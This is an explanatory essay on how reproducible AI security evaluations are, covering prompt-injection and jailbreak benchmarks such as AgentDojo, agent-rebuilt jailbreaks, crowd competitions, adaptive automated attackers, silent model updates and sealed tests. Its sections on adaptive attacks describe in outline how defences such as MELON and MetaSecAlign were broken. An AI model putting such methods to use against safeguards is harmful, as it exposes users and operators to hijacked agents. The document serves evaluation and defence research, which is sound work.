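ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the last two terms to match usage in other sciences, so older computing papers may use them the other way round. These definitions require a second measurement to agree with the first only "with stated precision", so a comparison has to include that precision. If the 40% came from AgentDojo's 629 cases and each case were an independent draw, two runs of an unchanged test would differ by less than about 5.4 points 95% of the time. By that standard, a second result of 43% would agree with the first, but a result of 25% would not.

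All three are possible with an open-weight model, because anyone can keep the file and run it again years later. A closed model, the most important part of the setup, stays on the developer's servers. Testers can request the same snapshot (an exact, dated version of the model), but they can't inspect it or keep a copy. They can therefore repeat their own result only approximately, and only while the developer serves that snapshot. The same limits apply to another team trying to reproduce it. Replicating the result on the same target with new code also requires the snapshot to be available. After it is withdrawn, another team can try the attack on its successor, but that would test a different claim, that both models have the weakness.

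Many attempts to repeat a result fail before the model's behaviour can be tested. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir et al., 2025) examined 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and supplied code or data, but in thirteen cases this material was too incomplete to run. None of the other five fully reproduced the published results; two seemed partly reproducible and three didn't seem reproducible.

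### What security papers leave out

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed security research in a similar way. They collected 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 accepted by eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Some study attacks on language models, and others use the models for security work such as finding vulnerabilities. Each paper had two independent reviewers from a team of fifteen, who compared their verdicts and took the cases they couldn't settle to a larger group.

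The reviewers looked for nine pitfalls, including unchecked labels from a model used as judge, test data that has leaked into training (a problem that fixed tests make worse), inputs too long for the model to read in full, and conclusions about large models based on tests of small ones. Every paper had at least one pitfall. The most common was what Evertz and colleagues call model ambiguity, where a paper doesn't identify its model precisely enough for others to use the same one. It affected 53 of the papers (73.6%) throughout and another nine in part.

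Researchers had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that reviewers found or thought likely in their papers. None had discussed model ambiguity, which a single sentence can usually fix. Some other pitfalls are harder to avoid, especially for people who can't see a developer's training data.

The review is better evidence that outsiders can't check this research than that the research is mistaken. Every paper had at least one pitfall, but for 62 of the 72 papers these included model ambiguity, and leaving out a version number doesn't make a result wrong. The reviewers also needed some judgement to apply their categories. Their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although only 25 of 648 verdicts had to go to the larger group.

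### How much a version can matter

To find out whether the missing details matter, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and told them to keep it confidential. They made about 1,000 attempts to extract it from each model, using 16 kinds of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the answer, so this test avoids most of the problems with judges.

The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts. The next snapshot, from January 2024, was more vulnerable and revealed it in 16.11%. With this many attempts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points. A paper that reported an attack's success rate on "GPT-3.5 Turbo" without naming the snapshot could therefore be off by a factor of more than three for a reader who used the other one. The two GPT-4 snapshots revealed the key in 9.56% and 8.05% of attempts, a much smaller difference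 that could easily be due to chance.

Open-weight models also vary because people often compress them by *quantization*, which stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The table gives attack success rates for three models at several levels of compression. Ollama is a program for running models, and TheBloke publishes compressed model files.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
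|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

At 4 bits, CodeLlama's rate was 15.5% from one source and 58.2% from the other. Evertz and colleagues attribute such gaps to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, though the compressed files or each source's prompt format may also have contributed. They also suggest that heavy compression makes models more vulnerable. That fits CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but under Ollama the most compressed Llama 2 leaked the key least often. It may have become more secure or just too incoherent to repeat a key.

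The choice of snapshot also matters when a model acts as a judge. In another test, Evertz and colleagues repeated a study of hate speech detection that had identified its model only as GPT-4. One snapshot detected 82% of the hateful posts and another detected 41%, though the second also raised fewer false alarms.

These models are old, and the open-weight ones are small, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a new snapshot or a compressed copy of a 2026 model would differ. They do show that versions of a model with the same name can differ greatly in security, and that nobody can predict the size or direction of the difference without measuring it.

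### Thirty jailbreaks rebuilt by agents

Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues released in February 2026, gives more reason for hope. It uses AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code. One agent extracts the steps, prompt templates and settings from a paper. A second writes code that fits a common library, and a third checks that code line by line against the extracted plan and sends back anything that deviates. The system then runs the attack with the paper's own dataset, target and judge, as far as possible, and compares the new success rate with the published one.

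The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, taking 28 minutes each on average. Let d be the new rate minus the published rate, in percentage points. The two obvious ways to average d over the 30 attacks give very different impressions:

mean deviation = (d₁ + … + d₃₀)/30 = +0.26

mean absolute gap = (|d₁| + … + |d₃₀|)/30 = 5.7.

In the mean deviation, an attack that does too well cancels one that does too badly. The largest gaps were +20 points, for an attack called SATA-MLM, and −16, for one called ISA. Together they average +2, which looks like a good match although both rebuilds were far off. The mean deviation therefore measures whether the system leans in one direction, while the mean absolute gap measures how far off a typical rebuild is. Someone who wants to use one particular attack needs the second figure. (Three of the differences in the published results table don't match the rates beside them.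 Recalculating from the rates gives the same mean deviation and a mean absolute gap of 5.9.)

By those rates, 18 of the 30 rebuilds came within 5 points of the original, the tolerance the Inspect Evals maintainers aimed for, and six missed by more than 10. Some of this variation is noise. If each measurement used 100 requests and the true rate was 80%, two independent measurements of an identical attack would differ by about 4.5 points on average. Chance is much less likely to explain gaps of 16 or 20 points.

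The procedure also raised the mean. When a rebuild fell more than 10 points short, a more persistent agent looked for the fault and revised the code, and the system kept the revision if it scored at least as well. Rebuilds that scored too high were not corrected this way. Six attacks got this extra pass, which raised the overall mean by roughly two points. Part of any such gain is luck, because retesting only the low scores and keeping the better result raises the average even if the new code is no better. A score well above the original is also a failed reproduction. SATA-MLM gained its 20 points partly because the agents had given it stronger retries, which made it a different attack.

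Fang and colleagues included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two public lists of harmful requests. This let the agents test each attack on the requests its paper had used, but it removed one of the main obstacles to reproducing a result and excluded papers that rely on private or home-made data. All the attacks they studied use text alone and don't need access to the model's weights, so the results are weak evidence about prompt injection against agents or about cyber ranges. Evertz and colleagues, by contrast, included every relevant paper they could find at their eight conferences.

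The targets also made close matches easier. Half of the published success rates were above 90%, so a rebuilt attack could exceed them by less than 10 percentage points. Most of the attacks were on GPT-4o or GPT-4. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks under common conditions, and the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 74.5% of the time on average. Against a target that weak, a mediocre copy may score nearly as well as the original attack. The results table also gives no model snapshot for these targets, the omission that Evertz and colleagues found most often.

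Jailbreak Foundry falls between a reproduction and a replication. For 22 attacks, the agents could read the original code but wrote their own versions without running the original. For the other eight, they had only the paper. To see how much the code helped, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both ways. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code. The original papers reported an average of 77.0%, which neither method matched closely. The code made a difference of about 5 points for attacks that consist mainly of a prompt template, and almost 49 points for one with an elaborate multi-turn scaffold. The code mostly supplied details that papers tend to leave out, such as defaults, retry rules and the exact answer format required of the target.

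Together, the two studies suggest that agents have made it easy to rebuild a well-described jailbreak, since an agent can reconstruct a missing retry rule from the original code. The identity of the target still seems to be a serious weakness, because an agent can't reconstruct a model that the developer has changed or removed.

### Why a served model doesn't stay the same

The smallest source of drift is randomness in serving. The same request often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a large open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said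 "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines used kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of these kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Testers can accept that slowdown on their own hardware, but they can't make a company that serves a closed model use these kernels.

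It is less clear how often this changes a refusal into an answer. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four fairly small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times at various temperatures and random seeds. The verdict (refused, partly answered or answered) varied between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature 0, it varied for 5% to 12%, though some of those changes came from the judge.

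Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, isolated batching and found a much smaller effect. An automatic scorer flagged 63 possible changes, but only 17 were real, or about 0.16% of the full set. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases, 22 changed again with ordinary software and none with kernels whose output does not depend on batch size. Batching therefore has a real but very small effect on refusals, at least in the three small models behind these figures, and an inaccurate scorer can make it look several times larger.

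Such changes partly cancel in a rate averaged over hundreds of requests, but they matter more when a paper rests on a few striking successes. They also matter in long agent runs, where one different word can lead to a different command and alter the rest of the run. A single run per case is weak evidence for claims about individual requests at normal temperatures. For one of Larsen's models, a single response matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

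Silent updates are harder to average away. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first tokens of a reply. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so they looked for lasting shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can compress it or change the software around it, so using an open model through someone else's server loses much of the benefit of openness. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two didn't reply.

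On average, each model changed 0.86 times per year of monitoring. If changes came at random at that rate, about 35% of hosted models would change within six months. But providers differed widely. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in the 19 models they tracked on OpenAI's own service, where the average rate would have produced about six. A dated snapshot hosted by its developer may therefore change less often than an open-weight model on a third party's server.

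This monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives. Neither method requires the provider's cooperation.

In security testing, publishing a successful attack also gives the developer a reason to change the target. The developer may retrain the model, alter its standing instructions, or add a filter that screens requests before they reach it. A filter may have no public version number, and a monitor that sends only the letter "x" wouldn't detect a filter that acts only on harmful requests. If a published jailbreak stops working, an outsider often can't tell whether the original claim was false or the developer has fixed the weakness.

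Finally, developers retire models. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives shutdown dates between March and October 2026 for eight of the ten GPT snapshots that Evertz and colleagues attacked. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down the other two on 14 January 2027, 13 months after *Chasing Shadows* appeared. It will shut down GPT-4.1 on the same day. Fang and colleagues compared attacks in Jailbreak Foundry with the published results, but by then the target models they used for 29 of the 30 attacks will no longer be available.

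OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal, but it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help a small research group. Hosted testing tools can shut down too. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to close on 30 November 2026, so anyone who kept a test only there had to move it.

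### A minimum record

A good record of a security test can let another team repeat the test while the model exists, and work out what went wrong if the results differ. Once the model is retired, the test can't be repeated, even with a good record.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) requires researchers to report the exact model version, the settings they chose and the dates of the study, and to publish all prompts. It also recommends reporting default settings, the type of quantization and any fingerprint the provider supplies. A fingerprint is a code that identifies the provider's current configuration. It can show that the configuration has changed, but nobody can use it to restore the old one. OpenAI describes the results of setting a random seed as only "(mostly) consistent", so a seed does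 not guarantee an exact repeat either.

Those guidelines cover software engineering in general. An adversarial evaluation also has an attacker, safeguards and often a sandbox, so its record needs more entries.

| Part of the test | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The dated snapshot, or the file's checksum and quantization; the provider or inference engine; the dates of the runs | Another team may attack a different model |
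| Settings | Temperature, seed, length limits and standing instructions, including defaults | A changed default looks like a changed model |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and any special permissions on the account | A new filter looks like a more robust model |
| Attack | Code version, prompts, retry rules and budget; the snapshot of any model that writes attacks | The rebuilt attack may be weaker or stronger |
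| Judge | Its snapshot, instructions and threshold | A change in the judge looks like a change in the target |
| Environment | Scaffold version, container image, tools and network access | The agent may have different opportunities |
| Results | Every output and verdict, with the time of each attempt | Nothing remains to check once the model is gone |
| Precision | The number of complete runs, and how far a new result may differ | Nobody can say whether a second result agrees |

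For the email agent, most of this fits on one page. The team would name the snapshot, the AgentDojo version and the attack file, and state that it ran all 629 cases at temperature 0 between 3 and 5 March, with one attempt per case. It would add the results of three complete runs, perhaps 39%, 40% and 42%, to show how much the rate varies without any deliberate change. It would put the outputs in a separate archive so other teams can reuse them instead of paying to repeat the runs.

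To help explain a later disagreement between results, the team can save a short list of harmless requests and send it to the target many times at the start and end of the test. Anyone reproducing the result can then send the same list and compare the spread of answers. A clear shift would be evidence that the provider has changed the model or the software that runs it, though seeing no shift wouldn't rule out a new safeguard.

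The other addition is a second target, an open-weight model that the team runs on its own hardware. Baltes and colleagues recommend an open model as a baseline for similar reasons. Suppose the original team got 40% on the closed model and 55% on the open one, and the new team gets 25% and 54%. The new team's attack and judge evidently work, so the closed model or its safeguards have probably changed. If the new team gets 25% and 35%, the fault is more likely in its setup. This check requires an extra round of tests, but it can help distinguish between these explanations, which the closed-model result alone can't do. It only works if both teams use the same model file, quantization and inference engine.

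Someone who only wants to report a flaw to a developer does not need a full record. The snapshot, the date, the complete exchange and a few repeated attempts are usually enough. The full record is needed for published rates and for comparisons that other people will use to choose a model or a defence.

### Whether to publish the attack

A complete record contains the attack itself, which is where reproducibility conflicts most directly with safety. Publishing the full record lets other researchers check the claim and defenders test their own systems, but it also gives the attack to anyone who wants to misuse it.

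Baltes and colleagues nearly argue for full publication. They say researchers must release every prompt as supplementary material, with exceptions for confidential or personal content. But they had ordinary software research in mind, where a prompt might ask a model to sort bug reports and would rarely endanger anyone. In security, Evertz and colleagues released all their code and data, and Fang and colleagues released Jailbreak Foundry. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is dual-use because it reduces engineering work for criminals as well as researchers. They call for responsible release but don't set out detailed rules. MLCommons, by contrast, keeps the attack texts in its jailbreak benchmark private.

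Evidence from five attacks in Jailbreak Foundry suggests that publishing an attack's method but keeping the code secret offers less protection than it appears to. If a paper describes a simple attack clearly, an agent can rebuild it in half an hour, with a success rate only about 5 points lower. Withholding the code of an elaborate attack is a bigger obstacle, but it hinders honest researchers just as much. Better coding agents will probably weaken the protection further.

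It also matters whether anyone can fix the weakness. The developer of a closed model can retrain it or add a filter, which makes the published attack much less useful to criminals. But people who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep the vulnerable version indefinitely. Delaying publication gives users time to add their own protections, but it doesn't remove the weakness from those copies.

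The prompts and the model's answers call for separate decisions about release, because the answers can be more dangerous. A role-playing template is often less harmful than the working malware a model writes in response. But other teams need the answers to check the judge, since some answers only look harmful.

Several intermediate forms of release are possible:

- *Delayed release.* The team tells the developer first and publishes after a fixed period. This suits closed models best. The delay has to be short, because a team that waits too long may publish an attack on a model that no longer exists.
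- *Partial release.* The team publishes the template and replaces the dangerous request with a placeholder, or publishes a few examples and a summary. Baltes and colleagues suggest similar measures for confidential prompts. Readers can understand the method but can't recalculate the rate.
- *Controlled access.* Qualified researchers get the full material under an agreement, as MLCommons' researchers have proposed for their benchmark. Someone has to decide who qualifies, and small or foreign groups may find it hard to get in.
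- *Testing on request.* The team keeps the attack on its own server and runs it against models that others submit. Outsiders see the results without the text, but they have to trust the team's code, and an attack sent to a developer's model reveals itself to that developer.
- *A published checksum.* The team releases a short code calculated from the attack files and keeps the files private. If it releases them later, anyone can confirm that they are the originals. The checksum alone gives no evidence that the attack works.

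For most jailbreaks of closed models, the best compromise is probably to publish the harness, the judge and a verdict for each attempt immediately, and the attack text once the developer has had a few weeks to respond. Harmful answers should go to other researchers under controlled access. Another team can then attempt a full reproduction before the model snapshot is withdrawn. The developer's fix may already have changed the result by then, so the original team should ask an outside group to confirm the result before the attack text is published.

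The case for secrecy is stronger when an attack gives people a dangerous ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere, or when it works on widely used open-weight models. In those cases, it would still be much better to have one or two independent groups reproduce the result privately than to have no one reproduce it, and the paper can name the groups and report their results. Readers would still have to trust people they can't check, but they would no longer depend on the original team alone.

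## Fixed tests, adaptive attackers and sealed tests

A test published in full is easy to repeat but also easy to prepare for. AgentDojo's 629 cases are on the internet, so a developer can train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, and someone designing a defence can adjust it until the published attacks fail. Another team may then reproduce the good score exactly, even though a new attack could still succeed.

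### Test data in the training data

Leakage happens when a model trains on material that later appears in its test. Evertz and colleagues found leakage, or thought it likely, in 47 of the 72 security papers they reviewed (65%). They judged that it affected at least part of the work in 20 of these papers. In the other 27, they had no direct proof but had good reason to suspect it, for example because the test data was public before the developer finished collecting training data.

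To measure the effect, they trained an open model for code, CodeT5+, to spot vulnerable functions in three public datasets. They set aside a fifth of each dataset as a test, then trained more copies of the model with growing portions of that test mixed into the training data. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real vulnerabilities the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Leaking 20% of the test raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 rose almost linearly with further leakage.

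Plain memorisation would produce roughly this result. If a model answers a leaked share λ of the test perfectly and scores B on the rest, its total score is λ + (1 − λ)B, which is a gain of λ(1 − B). With λ = 0.2 and B = 0.5, the gain is 0.1, although the model is no better at judging new code. (F1 doesn't average in quite this way, so the formula is only approximate.)

Evertz and colleagues also looked for leakage in seven existing models, four of them commercial. They took 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions from one of the datasets, gave each model the first half of each, and asked for the second half. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This is encouraging but doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can learn from an example without being able to reproduce it.

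A model can memorise the right answers in a vulnerability dataset. A list of attacks can get into training for a different reason, because developers have good reason to train their models against published jailbreaks so that criminals can no longer use them.

### The advantage of moving second

Suppose there are only two defences and two attacks, with these attack success rates:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
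|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0% | 90% |
| Defence 2 | 90% | 0% |

If the public test consists of attack A, the developer picks defence 1 and reports 0%. An attacker who studies defence 1 before choosing will use attack B and succeed 90% of the time. Let L(d, a) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. Then

developer moves second: max over a of (min over d of L(d, a)) = 0%

attacker moves second: min over d of (max over a of L(d, a)) = 90%.

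The first quantity can never be larger than the second, whatever numbers are in the table. A fixed public test lets the developer respond to the attacks, but in real use the attacker responds to the defence. An adaptive attack restores that order because testers design or tune it against the particular defence they are testing.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. These included careful prompting, training against known attacks, detectors that screen the model's inputs or outputs, and hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. For each defence, the researchers picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the target's response and used the most promising attempts to write new ones. The researchers allowed plenty of computing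 power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, in case an attack had only fooled the judge.

The original evaluations reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The clearest comparisons come from AgentDojo, where the environment stayed the same and only the attacks changed. Two prompting defences let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's own attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. AgentDojo's mailboxes, tasks and coded checks evidently still worked well as a test, but its fixed list of attack texts was out of date.

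Keeping a defence's design secret didn't help much either. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden instruction and compares the two runs. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had its full design.

These results describe what a determined attacker could do, not what to expect in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues accept that a detector can still be worth having because it stops unsophisticated attackers. The 12 figures can't be used to rank the defences because the tests differed.

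### Attackers can overfit too

An attack tuned on a handful of tasks may exploit quirks of those tasks, just as a defence may exploit quirks of a test. CAISI guarded against this in its AgentDojo tests by measuring new attacks on tasks it had held back. The new attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. CAISI chose that model because it was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed the new attacks in the office environment, but the attacks also worked in the travel, banking and chat environments without further tuning. The weakness was therefore in the model, and a real attacker could probably have exploited it without knowing much about the victim's set-up.

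How much training against adaptive attacks protects a model seems to depend on how varied the attacks are. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods that were new to both. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other. Forty tasks are too few to settle much, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four setups. They think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. Buyers therefore learn little about a model's security when a developer says it was trained on thousands of successful attacks.

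The researchers' own method, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques, did better. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents produced by this method. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries broke up to four of the same 40 tasks (10%). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had chosen those tasks after simple attacks worked on them in an unprotected model. Still, the first rate alone would have made the agents look almost immune.

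### Public competitions

Another way to get attackers who adapt is to pay many people to try. The security company Gray Swan runs contests on a website where anyone can attack anonymised models and win money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, which the UK's AI Security Institute and several large developers sponsored. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest from late 2025, in which CAISI reported that attackers had broken all 13 models.

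| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The models and scenarios were different, and in the later contest an attack usually counted only if the agent's final answer to the user also gave no sign of it. The similar success rates therefore don't mean that models had stopped improving.

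Judging at this scale needs both machines and people. In the spring contest, an automated judge gave a quick verdict, and participants who disagreed could appeal to experts at the government institutes. Appeals are a useful safeguard, but participants competing for prizes are more likely to appeal when the judge misses a successful attack than when it wrongly credits them with one.

The later contest shows why a success rate per attempt can be misleading. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded. But those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so a persistent attacker could succeed in about a third of them. Successful attacks on every model also kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

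Competitions have their own weaknesses as measurements. Participants choose what to attack, so effort is uneven. Gray Swan gave each person a different random set of model names to spread out the attempts, but a few skilled people still contributed a large share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single person, and some of the models would have looked safer if those four people had not taken part.

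Nobody can rerun a competition, because the participants have learned from it. Testers can save the winning attacks and reuse them as a fixed test. When Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks, many failed even against the model they had broken. How well an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had broken. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while none of those that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test should therefore draw on attacks that have beaten strong models, or it will make other strong models look safer than they are.

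Those attacks are also the most dangerous to publish. Gray Swan released the contest's software and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. The public sample is therefore fairly harmless, but nearly useless for testing closed models. Gray Swan shares the full collection with the British and American institutes and, on request, tests other people's models on a selection of the attacks.

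New rounds keep the attacks up to date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the later contest in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August. Each round can use new scenarios and newer models, but then a lower success rate in August than in April may only mean that the August scenarios were harder.

### Automated attackers overtake the crowd

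In the 2025 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people still did better than an automated search. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants, as a group, succeeded every time. The comparison favoured the people because one person's success counted as a success for the whole group.

By July 2026 the order had reversed in at least one test, where an automated attacker outperformed humans. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defending models, rewarding the attacker for each valid prompt injection and the defenders for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new approaches. *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker broke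 GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, compared with 13% for the human participants.

Part of that gap may reflect how hard the people tried. GPT-5.1 joined the contest only halfway through and received fewer attempts than the other models. GPT-Red could also query its target repeatedly and revise each attack. Even so, the result casts doubt on Dziemian and colleagues' claim that their rates were an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They reasoned that participants could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker would. But the rates aren't an upper bound if a better attacker with similar knowledge can break many more scenarios.

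OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, meaning those typed into the conversation itself. This is real progress against a strong attacker, but the model was trained to resist that same attacker. An adaptive attacker can become something like a fixed test if a developer uses it for both training and measurement.

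OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use its capabilities. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that only OpenAI can reproduce the 0.05% figure. An independent evaluator would need an attacker of similar strength that was not used to train the target.

### NIST's sealed tests

A sealed test withholds its items from the developers of the systems it measures. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a general programme of such tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's road map (2026) describes AITE as a neutral third-party test environment that uses data that can't have been in the models' training sets.

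AITE has two tracks. *Data providers* submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. They learn how well leading models do the task and don't have to build an evaluation themselves. *Model providers* submit a model and learn how it performs across a growing number of tasks, and how it compares with other models on the same data and measures. NIST publishes the results by model name, with a measure of uncertainty. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply, and NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive government material that isn't secret.

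None of the first three tasks is a security task, and no one is trying to make the model fail. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on tuning quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons), 10,000 on judging variants in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. In each task, the model receives text and an image and responds with text. The programme is very new and started with results from a single example model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, but warns that scores on the current few shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

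A security version could reuse much of this arrangement. One of AITE's stated purposes is to make use of data that shouldn't circulate publicly, and a collection of working attacks is a good example. Hiding a list of attacks prevents developers from fitting a defence to it, but the attacks still can't adjust to the defence. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a defence could do well on such a list and still fail against an attacker who studies the defence. A sealed security test therefore needs an adaptive attacker as well as hidden scenarios.

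Sealed tests also lose their secrecy with use. If the host sends test items to a model on its developer's servers, the developer can record them, so the host should run the model itself where possible. Repeated entries also leak information, even when developers see only their scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a 400-item test. If each version has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average, by luck alone. A host can limit this effect by restricting the number of entries or keeping some items for a final round.

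### Four kinds of test on four questions

| | Can outsiders repeat it? | Does it resist training to the test? | Does it approach the worst case? | Who must be trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public test | Yes, while the target exists | No | No | The developer, to say honestly what the model trained on |
| Sealed test | Only through the host | Mostly, until items leak | No, if the hidden attacks are fixed | The host, and whoever supplied the data |
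| Adaptive automated attack | Yes, if the attacking software is public | Partly, but not if the target trained against the same attacker | Closer, if the attacker is strong and well funded | Whoever built and ran the attacker |
| Human competition | No, only the saved attacks | Yes, while scenarios and attacks are new | Closer, if skilled people take part | The organiser, its judges and its sponsors |

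No row does well on every question, and trust is the hardest column to improve. Gray Swan, for instance, sells private evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks in public. Gray Swan (2026) says in the announcement of its new public tracker that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Those are the right commitments, but readers still can't see whether a large customer's displeasure would affect what it tests. Developers also sponsor the competitions and receive the attacks that worked on their models. They can use these attacks to fix weaknesses, which is a good reason to share them, but the same attacks are then a poor test of the next model.

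The right kind of test depends on its purpose. A fixed public test is enough for a developer who wants to know whether last month's change broke something. A buyer comparing models needs sealed scenarios, or at least very new ones. Anyone who claims that a defence works should have to show results against an adaptive attacker who knows the design. Academic groups can do a modest version of this. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to make it easy for other people to test attacks on it.

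### Errors in a test that nobody can inspect

The strongest argument for public tests is that outsiders can find their mistakes. For example, CAISI's staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. The *AgentDojo-Inspect* record from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, notes that most of the repairs have since been added to the original. If AgentDojo had been sealed, its faults could have distorted every published score for years.

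Some faults do little damage. If 5% of the injections sit in emails that no agent ever opens, every model's attack success rate is slightly too low, but the models' ranking probably stays the same. A fault that affects only some models is much worse. For example, if a tool rejects one developer's way of formatting requests, that developer's models can't use the tool to carry out the attacker's task, so they look secure.

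The host of a sealed test can still publish the scoring code, the success criteria and a few sample items. NIST already posts a test plan for each AITE task. The host can also let an independent auditor inspect a random sample of the items under a confidentiality agreement. If the auditor checks 100 items and finds no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the items are faulty. That limit is low enough to support a 20-point difference between two models' scores, but not a two-point difference.

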